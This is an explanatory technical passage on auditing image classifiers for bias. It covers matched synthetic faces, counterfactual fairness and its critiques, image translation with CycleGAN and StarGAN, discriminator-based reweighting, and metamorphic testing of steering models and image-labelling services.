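Balakrishnan and colleagues used the workers' ratings as the true labels instead of the program's instructions. In one grid, the program was supposed to draw a woman but the workers saw a man, so the face was labeled a man. A synthetic face has no gender or age of its own, and the researchers defined these attributes as what a casual observer would report.

They then removed every image that looked likely to be fake, or whose gender, skin colour or hair length was ambiguous, leaving 5,713 of the 8,000. They also removed children and teenagers so that they could compare the results with those for the adults in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, leaving 5,335. They removed individual images rather than whole grids, so some of the remaining faces had probably lost the counterparts they were meant to be compared with.

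A regression can make up for some of that loss. With perfectly matched data, the average effect of darker skin would simply be the error rate on the darker faces minus the error rate on the lighter ones. Where other attributes still differ, researchers estimate a covariate-adjusted effect, which allows for those differences. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with 17 yes-or-no variables $x_j$, such as "short hair" or "beard":

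$$\log \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Each coefficient $\beta_j$ is the change in the log odds of an error when one variable changes and the others do not. A coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds, so a 10% chance of error would become about 18%. The coefficients measure causal effects only if the effects add up as the formula assumes, the model includes every attribute that matters, and it leaves out any attribute that the one under study influences.

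### Skin colour or hair length

The tested models were two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a dataset built to be better balanced. On the real portraits of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had in 2017. On the synthetic faces, however, the classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair, and changing skin colour alone had no consistent effect. In the regression, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

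Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the experiment had removed a confounder. Skin colour and hair length are correlated among the women in the benchmark, so a classifier that judges gender by hair will seem biased against dark-skinned women. They would repair such a classifier by adding long-haired men and short-haired women of every race to its training data, along with more children and teenagers.

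The same numbers allow a less comfortable reading, in which the experiment defines a real disparity away. Let $e(h,a)$ be the error rate on women in group $a$ with hair length $h$. The error rate for the whole group is

$$E_a = \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, e(h,a)$$

Comparing matched images measures differences in $e(h,a)$ between groups at the same hair length. An audit of real people measures differences in $E_a$, which also depend on how common each hair length is in each group. For example, an experiment with matched images would correctly find that the made-up classifier, which labels a face "woman" only when the hair is long, treats matched women from groups A and B alike. In the new domain, women in group B would still have eight times as many errors as women in group A, because short hair is more common in group B.

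Balakrishnan and colleagues would accept this arithmetic. They point out that an auditor can combine the effects measured in an experiment with the make-up of a population to predict how much harm each group in it would suffer. The remaining dispute is over which of the two quantities should be called "bias". The differences in $e(h,a)$ are more useful to an engineer repairing a classifier, while $E_a$ matters more to a government deciding whether to buy it. Matched images alone are not enough to calculate $E_a$.

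Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test the products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, because companies can change their systems at any time, which would have stopped other researchers from repeating the work. Their result on skin colour is therefore good evidence about two research classifiers with a similar pattern of errors, but weaker evidence about the products. The experiment also cannot test Buolamwini and Gebru's suggestion that dark skin might go together with facial geometries that were rare in the training data, because its edits darken the skin and deliberately leave the rest of the face alone.

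### Matched pairs for face recognition

Face recognition is harder to test this way because the correct answer depends on identity, and synthetic faces do not belong to anyone. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) had human observers judge whether two faces showed the same person. They generated 1,000 random faces with EG3D, a GAN that can turn a head in three dimensions, and kept 100 that were realistic and different from one another. They made six versions of each, a man and a woman for each of three apparent races (Black, White and East Asian). They varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of every version, which produced 10,200 faces in all.

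Liang and colleagues arranged the faces into 48,000 pairs. In 12,000 pairs, both images came from the same version and were meant to show one person. In the other 36,000, the images came from different starting faces but had the same race and gender. Nine people rated each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and used the average of the other five as the ground truth. Including ratings of single images, they collected 555,000 annotations.

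A public classifier, rather than people, labelled 100,000 synthetic faces by race and gender, and the directions for those attributes were fitted to its labels. Other pretrained models supplied the labels for age and expression. Three years earlier, Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided using classifier labels because they feared that a classifier's biases would affect the edits. Human raters checked the finished faces and found that skin tone, gender, age and expression had changed as intended in all groups. Their check would not detect changes in features they were not asked about.

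A face recognition model turns each picture into a list of numbers and declares a match if two lists are similar enough. It can fail in two ways:

$$\text{FNMR} = \frac{\text{same-person pairs rejected}}{\text{all same-person pairs}}, \qquad \text{FMR} = \frac{\text{different-person pairs accepted}}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). Comparing groups at a single threshold could therefore mislead, so Liang and colleagues plotted a curve for each group that shows both rates at every threshold. They tested three public research models.

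All three models had their lowest errors on White men and women. When the pose changed, the gaps between races were large, and one model did much worse on Black women than on anyone else. When age changed, every model did worst on Black men. Changes in lighting affected the groups more evenly, although one model was clearly worse on Black and East Asian women. Differences between men and women were less consistent.

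So matching does not always make a racial gap disappear. The contrast with the earlier result on skin colour is smaller than it looks, because Balakrishnan and colleagues changed skin tone, while Liang and colleagues changed whatever features a classifier uses to tell Black, White and East Asian faces apart. Those may include the shape of the nose and eyes as well as skin colour. Liang and colleagues' curves show that these features together affect recognition, but not which of them are responsible.

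The human judgements are another possible source of error. People recognise faces from their own group more easily, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world. If most annotators found Black faces hard to tell apart, their judgements would be less reliable for the groups on which the models did worst. However, the ratings showed no such difference between groups. Annotators might also have thought two pictures showed the same person because an edit had left the hairstyle intact, but the trends were similar when the hair was removed from the images.

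In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) reused the images, in a version with 18,000 faces, to test CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. They measured the strength of an association as the difference between the score for a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person" and the score for "a photo of a person".

Smiling changed CLIP's associations more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. An audit that compares age groups without controlling for expression and lighting could easily reach the wrong conclusion. The associations for Black women were also unusually extreme. Frowning Black women had the weakest association with competence of any group, and Black women with the broadest smiles had the strongest.

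Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis of age on two collections of real photographs, with 38,744 and 14,630 faces, and the distinctive pattern for Black women was no longer evident. They explained that expression, lighting and pose vary freely in real photographs and obscure the pattern. They also took the same side in the older dispute, describing the errors on dark-skinned women in *Gender Shades* as better explained by bias in the test sets.

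Their explanation is plausible, but the synthetic faces themselves could also have produced the pattern. All the groups come from the same 100 starting faces, so the faces vary less than those of real people, and any difference between groups stands out more. Hausladen and colleagues did find that real and synthetic images gave similar values on six standard measures of bias, but they also found small differences in brightness between the synthetic groups, which they left for others to investigate. Real photographs labelled for expression, lighting and pose would help to settle the matter, because an auditor could then compare photographs that match on all three.

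Later work has kept the experimental design and changed the generator. *GANDiff-FR* (2025) combines a GAN with a diffusion model, and describes 10,000 faces balanced across five demographic groups. True positive rates differed between groups by 2.5 percentage points for a recognition model called AdaFace and by 6.3 points for an alternative. Lighting accounted for 42% of the remaining bias. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) applies the idea to five fake-face detectors, using one set of images from a GAN and another from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. The study ran 250 tests. At the usual significance level of 1%, about two or three would give a false alarm by chance, so it used a much stricter threshold. Any audit that edits many attributes needs a similar correction.

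### Letting the consequences change too

Holding everything else fixed can produce odd pictures. If a face ages by 40 years and keeps its thick brown hair, it may not look like an older version of the same person. Some researchers therefore hold fixed only the attributes that the edited one does not influence.

The idea comes from a definition by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols, with $X$ for the person's other features:

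$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid X=x, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid X=x, A=a)$$

The subscript $A \leftarrow a'$ means setting the group to $a'$ and letting the effects follow. To work out those effects, researchers need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each attribute to the attributes it affects.

Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, built a generator that follows such a graph. Given an image $x$ with attributes $a$, an encoder $E$ first infers the latent point, which represents everything about the picture that the attributes do not. The program then sets the chosen attribute to its new value and updates every attribute further along the arrows, giving a new list $a_c$. The generator then draws the counterfactual image, $x_c = G(E(x,a), a_c)$. Because the encoder is imperfect, even an unedited reconstruction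 differs slightly from the original photograph, so Dash and colleagues compared each edited image with the reconstruction rather than the photograph.

Let $p_{\text{up}}$ be the share of images for which the tested model's decision is "no" on the reconstruction and "yes" on the edited version, and let $p_{\text{down}}$ be the share for which it changes the other way. Their measure of bias is

$$\text{bias} = p_{\text{up}} - p_{\text{down}}$$

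It ranges from $-1$ to 1, and they treated values beyond 0.05 in either direction as significant. They applied it to a classifier that they had trained on CelebA to predict whether annotators had marked a face as attractive:

| Edit (2020) | Decisions that flipped | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
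| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Changing hair colour alone had little effect, but adding pale skin raised the score by 0.09 to 0.14. Brightening the whole picture did not have the same effect, so brightness alone does not explain the increase. The classifier may have learned this bias from the people who labelled CelebA, in which case the bias began in the dataset. Dash and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a penalty for scoring an image and its edited version differently. The bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%.

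The last row of the table shows a weakness in the measure. Brightening an image flipped nearly one decision in five, but the flips went equally in both directions and cancelled out. Dash and colleagues' proof that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair holds only if the bias is zero for each image separately. Counterfactual fairness must hold for every individual, and the average bias can be zero even when many individuals get a different decision. Reports of the score should therefore always include the share of decisions that flipped.

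The graph for hair and skin has no arrows between attributes, so these edits are much like those of Denton and colleagues. For age, Dash and colleagues drew arrows from youth to grey hair, receding hairlines and glasses, so that ageing a face could change all of them. The bias was −0.136 for making young faces old and 0.087 for making old faces young. An auditor who kept the hair and glasses fixed would be measuring a different effect, and might well find a smaller bias. Neither measurement is wrong, but the choice between them depends on a graph that someone has to draw. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on an accurate graph, and call the method an early prototype that is not suitable for deployment. They left out "Male" because they could not draw a graph for it free of social bias.

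### Whether race and gender can be switched

Some philosophers and legal scholars think a better causal graph would not resolve the difficulty with "Male". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal graphs misrepresent what a social group is. A graph with an arrow from sex to some outcome assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow is a separate mechanism that could be changed without disturbing the others. This implies that sex is a trait people have apart from everything it leads to. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a society, and without them there would be nothing left for sex discrimination to target.

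Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, treats the choice of department as a step between sex and admission, and defines discrimination as the direct effect of sex that remains when the department is held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this already assumes a view of what sex is. They do not discuss matched faces, but hair length has the same role in the dispute over skin colour as the department has in the Berkeley case. If the ways Black women wear their hair are part of what it is to be a Black woman in a given society, then holding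 hair fixed removes some of what the auditor set out to study.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a further problem about similarity. To judge whether Nora would have got a loan had she not been Latina, someone has to imagine a version of her who is not Latina but is otherwise as similar as possible. Her name, neighbourhood, school and income might all have been different too, so they have to decide which of these to hold fixed, and different choices can lead to opposite verdicts about the same decision.

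Denton and colleagues replied to this criticism, which Kohler-Hausmann had already published in a law review, that their method changes visible features, such as a beard, rather than anyone's race or gender. These features may be strongly correlated with a group but "neither constitute nor are determined by the group". Balakrishnan and colleagues did vary gender and skin colour, but they said that they measured how observers perceive a face, not who the person is.

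This reply works for the narrow result. A classifier receives only pixels, so an auditor can determine whether adding lipstick changes its output without defining gender. The objection still applies when the auditor calls the result gender bias, because that label depends on who wears lipstick and what wearing it means. It also applies more strongly to Liang and colleagues, who edited faces by race, than to a study that adds a goatee.

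Kasirzadeh and Smart ask researchers to state openly the choices and value judgements behind each counterfactual, not to give up counterfactuals altogether. For matched images, this would mean saying which features an edit changes, which it holds fixed, and why. "Darker skin with the same hair and facial structure" accurately describes what Balakrishnan and colleagues tested, and is much less likely than "race" to mislead readers about their findings.

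## Translating real data into a new domain, and what discriminators do

An auditor can avoid much of the work of rating synthetic faces by starting with a real record and changing only its domain, for example by making a photograph of a sunny road look rainy. The real record already has a true label, and everything the edit doesn't change is authentic. The original is also a control, because any change in the tested model's output must come from the edit.

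This makes translation look like the safest kind of synthetic test, but only if the edit changes just the domain and the correct answer stays the same. A road bends the same way in any weather, but a skin lesion may not look the same on darker skin, and a face may no longer show the same person after an edit to its apparent race.

### Learning to translate without pairs

The most direct way to train a translator is with pairs of pictures that show the same thing in both domains. Such pairs rarely exist. For example, nobody can photograph one patient's skin in two different tones. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only a separate collection of pictures from each domain.

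CycleGAN has two generators and two discriminators. The generator $G$ turns source images into target images, and $F$ does the reverse. One discriminator, $D_T$, tries to tell real target images from the output of $G$, while the other, $D_S$, does the same for source images and the output of $F$. With $x$ for a source image and $x'$ for a target image, the adversarial loss for $G$ is

$$L_{\text{adv}}(G, D_T) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}[\log D_T(x')] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_T(G(x)))]$$

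This loss checks only whether the output looks as if it belongs to the target domain. $G$ could turn a photograph of one street into a convincing picture of a different street in the rain. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which compares each image with the result of translating it there and back:

$$L_{\text{cyc}}(G,F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\lVert G(F(x')) - x' \rVert_1$$

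The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The full objective is

$$L = L_{\text{adv}}(G, D_T) + L_{\text{adv}}(F, D_S) + \lambda L_{\text{cyc}}(G,F)$$

In each round, the program translates a source image with $G$, translates the result back with $F$, and measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. It then does the same in reverse, starting from a target image. It adjusts the generators to lower $L$ and the discriminators to raise it. Zhu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, which gives the reconstruction error a large weight.

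Cycle consistency rules out many bad translations, but not all. Suppose half the people in each domain are smiling. $G$ could turn every smile into a frown and every frown into a smile, and $F$ could turn them back. The translated faces would still have the right proportion of smiles, and the reconstructions would be perfect, so the loss would not penalise the error.

The adversarial loss can also encourage unwanted changes. If 1% of the women in the source collection and 40% of those in the target collection have short hair, $D_T$ can use hair length to recognise translated images, and $G$ can lower its loss by making women's hair shorter in the images it produces. The translator can learn any difference between the two collections, including confounders.

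CycleGAN handles two domains at a time. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, pointed out that translating between $k$ domains in this way takes $k(k-1)$ generators, or twelve for four domains. They used "domain" broadly, for any set of images that share an attribute value, such as blond hair. StarGAN has a single generator, $G(x,c)$, which receives an image and a label $c$ for the domain it should move to. Its discriminator has two outputs: whether the image is real, and which domain it belongs to. The generator minimises

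$$L_G = L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{cls}}\,\mathbb{E}[-\log D_{\text{cls}}(c \mid G(x,c))] + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x - G(G(x,c),c') \rVert_1$$

where $D_{\text{cls}}$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to a domain and $c'$ is the image's original domain. The second term rewards the generator for making the requested change, and the third is the cycle-consistency loss, with one generator making both trips. The discriminator learns to recognise domains from real images only.

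StarGAN can also combine datasets with different labels. Choi and colleagues trained it on celebrity photographs from CelebA and 4,824 laboratory photographs of 67 people making eight expressions. CelebA has no labels for emotions such as anger, so an input to the generator specified which dataset's labels to use and which to ignore. The trained generator could make a celebrity look angry or afraid. An auditor who used those edits would be relying on how the 67 volunteers posed each emotion.

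Neither method prevents an edit to one attribute from altering another. *FairFaceGAN* (2020) is designed to keep translation from changing protected attributes by accident. In a survey, 73 people compared its images with those of StarGAN and one other method, and rated FairFaceGAN best for image quality and for preserving the protected attribute.

### The jobs of a discriminator

In these translators, the discriminators help to create new images, which an auditor can use as test data. Researchers also use discriminators for purposes that produce no test data at all:

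| What the discriminator tries to detect | Example | What the method produces |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an image is real | CycleGAN | Translated images, usable as tests |
| Which domain or attribute an image shows | StarGAN | Translated images, usable as tests |
| An attribute in the encoded form of an image | Fader network | Edited images, usable as tests |
| The domain, from a classifier's internal features | Domain-adversarial training | A changed classifier |
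| The group a synthetic record belongs to | FairGAN | New training data |
| Which domain a real record came from | Density ratio | Weights for an existing test set |

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to train a classifier for a new domain that has images but no labels. The network has three parts. The first turns each image into a list of features. The second predicts the label from those features, and the third predicts from the same features which domain the image came from. If the third part cannot predict the domain, the features contain little information about it.

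Networks learn by working backwards from an error to find out how each parameter contributed to it. This gives a gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and the program moves the parameters the opposite way. Ganin and colleagues placed a "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. The feature parameters $\theta_f$ therefore change by

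$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the step. The features become better for predicting the label and worse for predicting the domain, while the domain classifier keeps trying to improve.

The method relies on an earlier theorem that gives an upper limit on a classifier's error rate in a new domain. Apart from terms that shrink as the samples grow, the limit is the sum of the error rate in the source domain, a distance between the domains, and a term $\beta$. A common estimate of the distance is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier that tries to tell the domains apart. The estimate is 0 if that classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. The term $\beta$ is at least the lowest combined error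 that any single classifier of the same type could achieve in both domains, and measuring that error requires labels from the new domain.

An auditor could use the distance as a warning that a test set is out of date, but it does not measure bias. Two hospitals' X-rays might be easy to tell apart only because each hospital prints its name in the corner.

The same technique can remove information about a group. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a review, notes that predicting outcomes for a disadvantaged group can be thought of as predicting in a different domain. If the third part of the network is trained to predict a person's sex, gradient reversal makes the features less informative about sex. This may produce a fairer model, but it does not show whether the original model was unfair.

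A Fader network uses a similar idea to create test images. An encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$, and a discriminator learns to predict an attribute $a$, such as apparent gender, from $E(x)$. The encoder learns to prevent this by removing information about $a$ while keeping everything else. A decoder learns to rebuild the original image from $E(x)$ and the value of $a$. Since $E(x)$ no longer reveals the attribute, the decoder must use the value of $a$. A user can then change that value to get an edited version of the same photograph.

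FairGAN uses a second discriminator to remove group information from a whole synthetic dataset. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018), in *FairGAN*, worked with a standard collection of 48,842 US income records. Their generator receives a person's sex, $s$, and produces the other attributes and an income class. The first discriminator, $D_1$, compares the results with real records. The second, $D_2$, sees only synthetic records without the sex column and tries to guess the sex. The generator minimises

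$$V = V_1(G,D_1) + \lambda V_2(G,D_2)$$

where $V_1$ measures how well $D_1$ tells real records from synthetic ones and $V_2$ how well $D_2$ tells the sexes apart. The two aims conflict, because men and women do differ in the real records. No generator can copy those records exactly and also make the sexes indistinguishable.

In the real data, the shares of men and women earning more than $50,000 differed by 19.9 percentage points. An ordinary GAN reproduced most of this gap (18.0 points), while FairGAN reduced it to 4.1. Assigning sex at random to synthetic records reduced it further, to 0.3 points, but the other attributes were still as informative about sex as before, so a classifier trained on those records could still discriminate. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested how well a simple classifier could infer sex from the other attributes. Its error rate, averaged over the two sexes,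 was 15% on the real data and 39% on FairGAN's data; random guessing would give 50%.

FairGAN's records are meant for training fairer classifiers and would make a poor test set for bias. A biased model that relied on attributes linked to sex would treat men and women more alike on these records than on real ones, because the generator has weakened those links.

In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Mitigating Biases in Machine Learning Systems*, Abusitta, Aïmeur and Abdel Wahab (2019) used a GAN to reduce bias but not to find it. They first trained a classifier on the same kind of income data, compared its predictions between groups, and found that it treated African Americans and women worse. They then used a conditional GAN to generate more training records for those groups.

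### Reweighting the test set

A discriminator can help an auditor estimate errors in a new domain without generating anything. Suppose it sees equal numbers of real records from the source domain, with distribution $p_S$, and from the new domain, with distribution $p_T$, and estimates the probability that each record comes from the new one. By the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues derived for real and synthetic images, the best possible discriminator is

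$$D(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x) + p_T(x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

The second quantity is the density ratio. If $D(x) = 0.8$, the ratio is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so a record like $x$ is four times as likely in the new domain as in the source domain. If the discriminator was trained on $n_S$ source records and $n_T$ new ones, the auditor has to multiply this ratio by $n_S/n_T$.

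The auditor can use the ratio as a weight, $w_i$, for each labelled record in the existing test set. The estimated error rate in the new domain is

$$\hat{E}_T = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. This requires records from the new domain, but not their labels. It is valid under covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same.

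The made-up classifier that labels a face "woman" only if the hair is long shows how much this can reveal. In that example, the share of women with short hair rises from 1% to 5% in group A and from 1% to 40% in group B. If the share of women in each group stays the same and the discriminator is perfect, a short-haired woman in group B gets a weight of $0.40/0.01 = 40$, and a long-haired one gets $0.60/0.99 \approx 0.61$. With 1,000 women from group B, ten of them short-haired, the estimated error rate is

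$$\frac{10 \times 40}{10 \times 40 + 990 \times 0.606} \approx 40\%$$

The same calculation gives 5% for group A, so reweighting recovers the hidden gap of 35 points. The auditor does not have to think of hair length, as long as the discriminator detects it.

But the estimate for group B depends heavily on ten women. By a common measure, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, the 1,000 weighted photographs contain only as much information as about 61 unweighted ones. If the source dataset had no short-haired women, there would be nobody to give a large weight to, and the method would miss the problem completely. It also fails if the discriminator can separate the domains by something trivial, such as the hospital's name on an X-ray, because every source record then gets a weight close to zero and the estimate depends on tiny differences between those weights.

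Researchers have mostly used density ratios to train models. *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* (2022) gives more weight during training to source records that resemble those in the target domain. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows that labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to train a fair and accurate classifier under certain assumptions. One assumption, similar to Asiaee and Aryan's, is that the features the model uses have the same distribution in both domains among people with the same label and group. This excludes cases like the hair example. Researchers are still studying how to estimate accuracy without labels, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) addresses the problem for image classifiers.

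### Rain and snow on the road

One of the clearest demonstrations of translation as a test concerns driving rather than fairness. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested three neural networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. They used sunny footage released by the online education company Udacity and 2,000 frames from YouTube videos, half showing heavy snow and half hard rain. They translated the frames with UNIT, a relative of CycleGAN that encodes both domains into one shared latent space. To add snow, they encoded a sunny frame and decoded it with the generator for snowy scenes.

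Nobody had to know the correct steering angle. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing: instead of checking an answer, they check a relation that should hold between two answers. A program that calculates sines, for instance, should satisfy $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$ for every $x$. Here the angle should be about the same before and after the weather changes. Zhang and colleagues counted the frames in which it changed by more than a set amount:

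| Steering model (2018) | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in Udacity's competition, but Rwightman was by far the most stable in bad weather. Testing only on sunny footage had hidden how much less stable Autumn and Chauffeur were in those conditions.

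Autumn's results are suspiciously extreme. Whenever rain changed its answer by more than 10 degrees, the change was more than 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues thought this was probably because Autumn, unlike Chauffeur, does not use a history of earlier frames. But Autumn may have reacted to the translation itself. It calculates how things move from one frame to the next, and UNIT translates each frame separately, so synthetic rain may flicker in a way that real rain does not. Comparing translated frames with untouched ones cannot separate the two explanations, because any effect of the generator would look like an effect of the weather.

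An auditor could turn this into a fairness test by adding the same rain to pictures of pedestrians from two groups and comparing how often a detector misses people in each group.

### Editing the faces of people at work

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, applied the idea to fairness by testing whether commercial image-labelling services respond to a person's apparent gender or race when everything else in the picture stays the same. They searched Google Images for 129 occupations, adding words such as "female" or "Asian" to get a more varied set of people, and collected 64,500 photographs. They then edited the faces with a modified Fader network and sent the results to services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai.

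Joo and Kärkkäinen chose a Fader network because they thought the latent directions used by Denton and colleagues left gender entangled with other attributes. A Fader network learns directly from attribute labels, but the labels may still be correlated with other features in the training data. Joo and Kärkkäinen therefore gave the network separate controls for attributes such as smiling and age and kept those fixed. They also pasted only the edited facial skin back into the photograph, so that the hair, clothes and background stayed real.

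For gender, they made seven versions of each face. The attribute value $a$ ran from −2 (most feminine) to 2 (most masculine), although the training data covered only −1 to 1. For each label, such as "nurse", they divided the number of images that received it at each value of $a$ by the number at the neutral value, 0, and fitted a straight line. The slope of this line measures how strongly the label depends on the face. These are some of the results:

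| Service (2020) | More frequent with feminine faces | Slope | More frequent with masculine faces | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nurse | −0.031 | Attorney | 0.113 |
| Google | Secretary | −0.140 | Engineer | 0.038 |
| IBM | Anchorperson | −0.213 | Scientist | 0.254 |
| Clarifai | Receptionist | −0.268 | Surgeon | 0.087 |

IBM's slope of 0.254 for "scientist" means that if 100 neutral faces received the label, about 75 would receive it at −1 and about 125 at 1, even though the uniforms and laboratories in the pictures were the same. Joo and Kärkkäinen thought the services had probably learned these associations from pictures on the web, and found that 86% of the nurses in their image searches were women.

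The services were less sensitive to race, and some results did not follow familiar stereotypes. IBM used "scientist" more often for faces edited to look Black (−0.183) and "dermatologist" more often for faces edited to look White (0.127). Its largest slope for race was for "woman orator" (−0.69). Dividing by the neutral count makes common and rare labels comparable, but it also lets a few images produce a steep slope for a rare label. Joo and Kärkkäinen listed only slopes with a p-value below 0.001, but the services use thousands of labels, so a few could pass even that threshold by chance.

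The design avoids one weakness of the driving test, because all seven versions of a face come from the same network, so any trace it leaves in every image largely cancels out when the versions are compared. A trace that grows with the size of the edit would remain, and the most extreme versions went beyond anything in the training data. Joo and Kärkkäinen also relied on the network's design to keep other features constant, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues had people rate every face.

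The slopes are good evidence that the services' labels depended on the face itself. They leave out the effects of hair and clothes, so the difference between real photographs of male and female scientists could be larger or smaller.

### Faces moved between racial groups

Few studies use translation to look for unfairness. Most work on translating faces between groups aims to improve training data, but it also shows how well the translation works.

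In *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation*, Yucer, Akçay and colleagues (2020) trained six CycleGANs, one for each pair of four groups that they called African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They made three extra versions of each person in a training set, one for each of the other groups, so that a face recognition model would learn to rely less on race to identify people.

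On a balanced training set of 1,200 people, the extra images helped most groups slightly. With ArcFace, a standard training method, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.3% on African faces and from 81.8% to 82.8% on Asian faces, but fell from 86.9% to 86.0% on Caucasian faces. On the full, unbalanced set of more than 8,000 people, Yucer and colleagues translated only the non-Caucasian faces. The spread in accuracy between groups narrowed, but the largest change was a fall from 94.7% to 93.7% on Caucasian faces, and average accuracy dropped slightly.

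Yucer and colleagues also ran the translated faces through a race classifier, which assigned only 49% of them to the intended group, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Training CycleGAN for longer raised the figure but made the images less useful for face recognition. They explained that CycleGAN first changes features such as skin colour, eye structure and hair colour, and then changes the features that identify the person.

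Either fault would distort an audit. If half the edits fail and have no effect on the tested model, a true effect of 10 percentage points will look like about 5. If the edits succeed but change the person's identity, a face recognition model may be correct to classify the original and edited faces as different people. An auditor would need to check the group and identity of every translated face before attributing an error to the model.

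Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, did use CycleGAN to look for unfairness. Their system, DeepFAIT, translates a real face from one race or gender to another and calls the original an "unfair sample" if the tested model's answer changes:

$$M(x) \neq M(T_{A \to B}(x))$$

Here $M$ is the tested model and $T_{A \to B}$ is the translation from group $A$ to group $B$. To discourage unnecessary changes, they added a penalty for any difference between the translated image and the original. This penalty also discourages the changes needed for translation, since an unchanged image would have the lowest penalty.

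DeepFAIT then measures how much each artificial neuron's activity differs between the two versions of a face, and uses a statistical test to see whether these differences vary between faces for which the model's answer changed and faces for which it did not. It uses the neurons that pass this test to measure how thoroughly a set of images has tested the model's fairness, and to choose images for retraining. In experiments on models for two face datasets, VGGFace and FairFace, Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that these measures were highly correlated with fairness.

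An outside auditor could not do this with a commercial service that returns only answers. The definition of an unfair sample also attributes every changed answer to the model, but errors by a translator like that of Yucer and colleagues would cause some of those changes.

### Medical images

A translator tends to learn every difference between two collections, which can be useful when researchers want to find those differences. In 2020, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* described a CycleGAN that turned chest X-rays of people without COVID-19 into images resembling those of people with it, and the reverse, to see which features would have to change. If a translator alters something outside the body, such as a printed marker, that feature probably differs between the two collections, and a classifier could be using it as a shortcut. This method finds bias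 in the dataset, but researchers still have to test whether a particular model relies on it. *RoentMod* (2025) also modifies chest X-rays to identify shortcuts.

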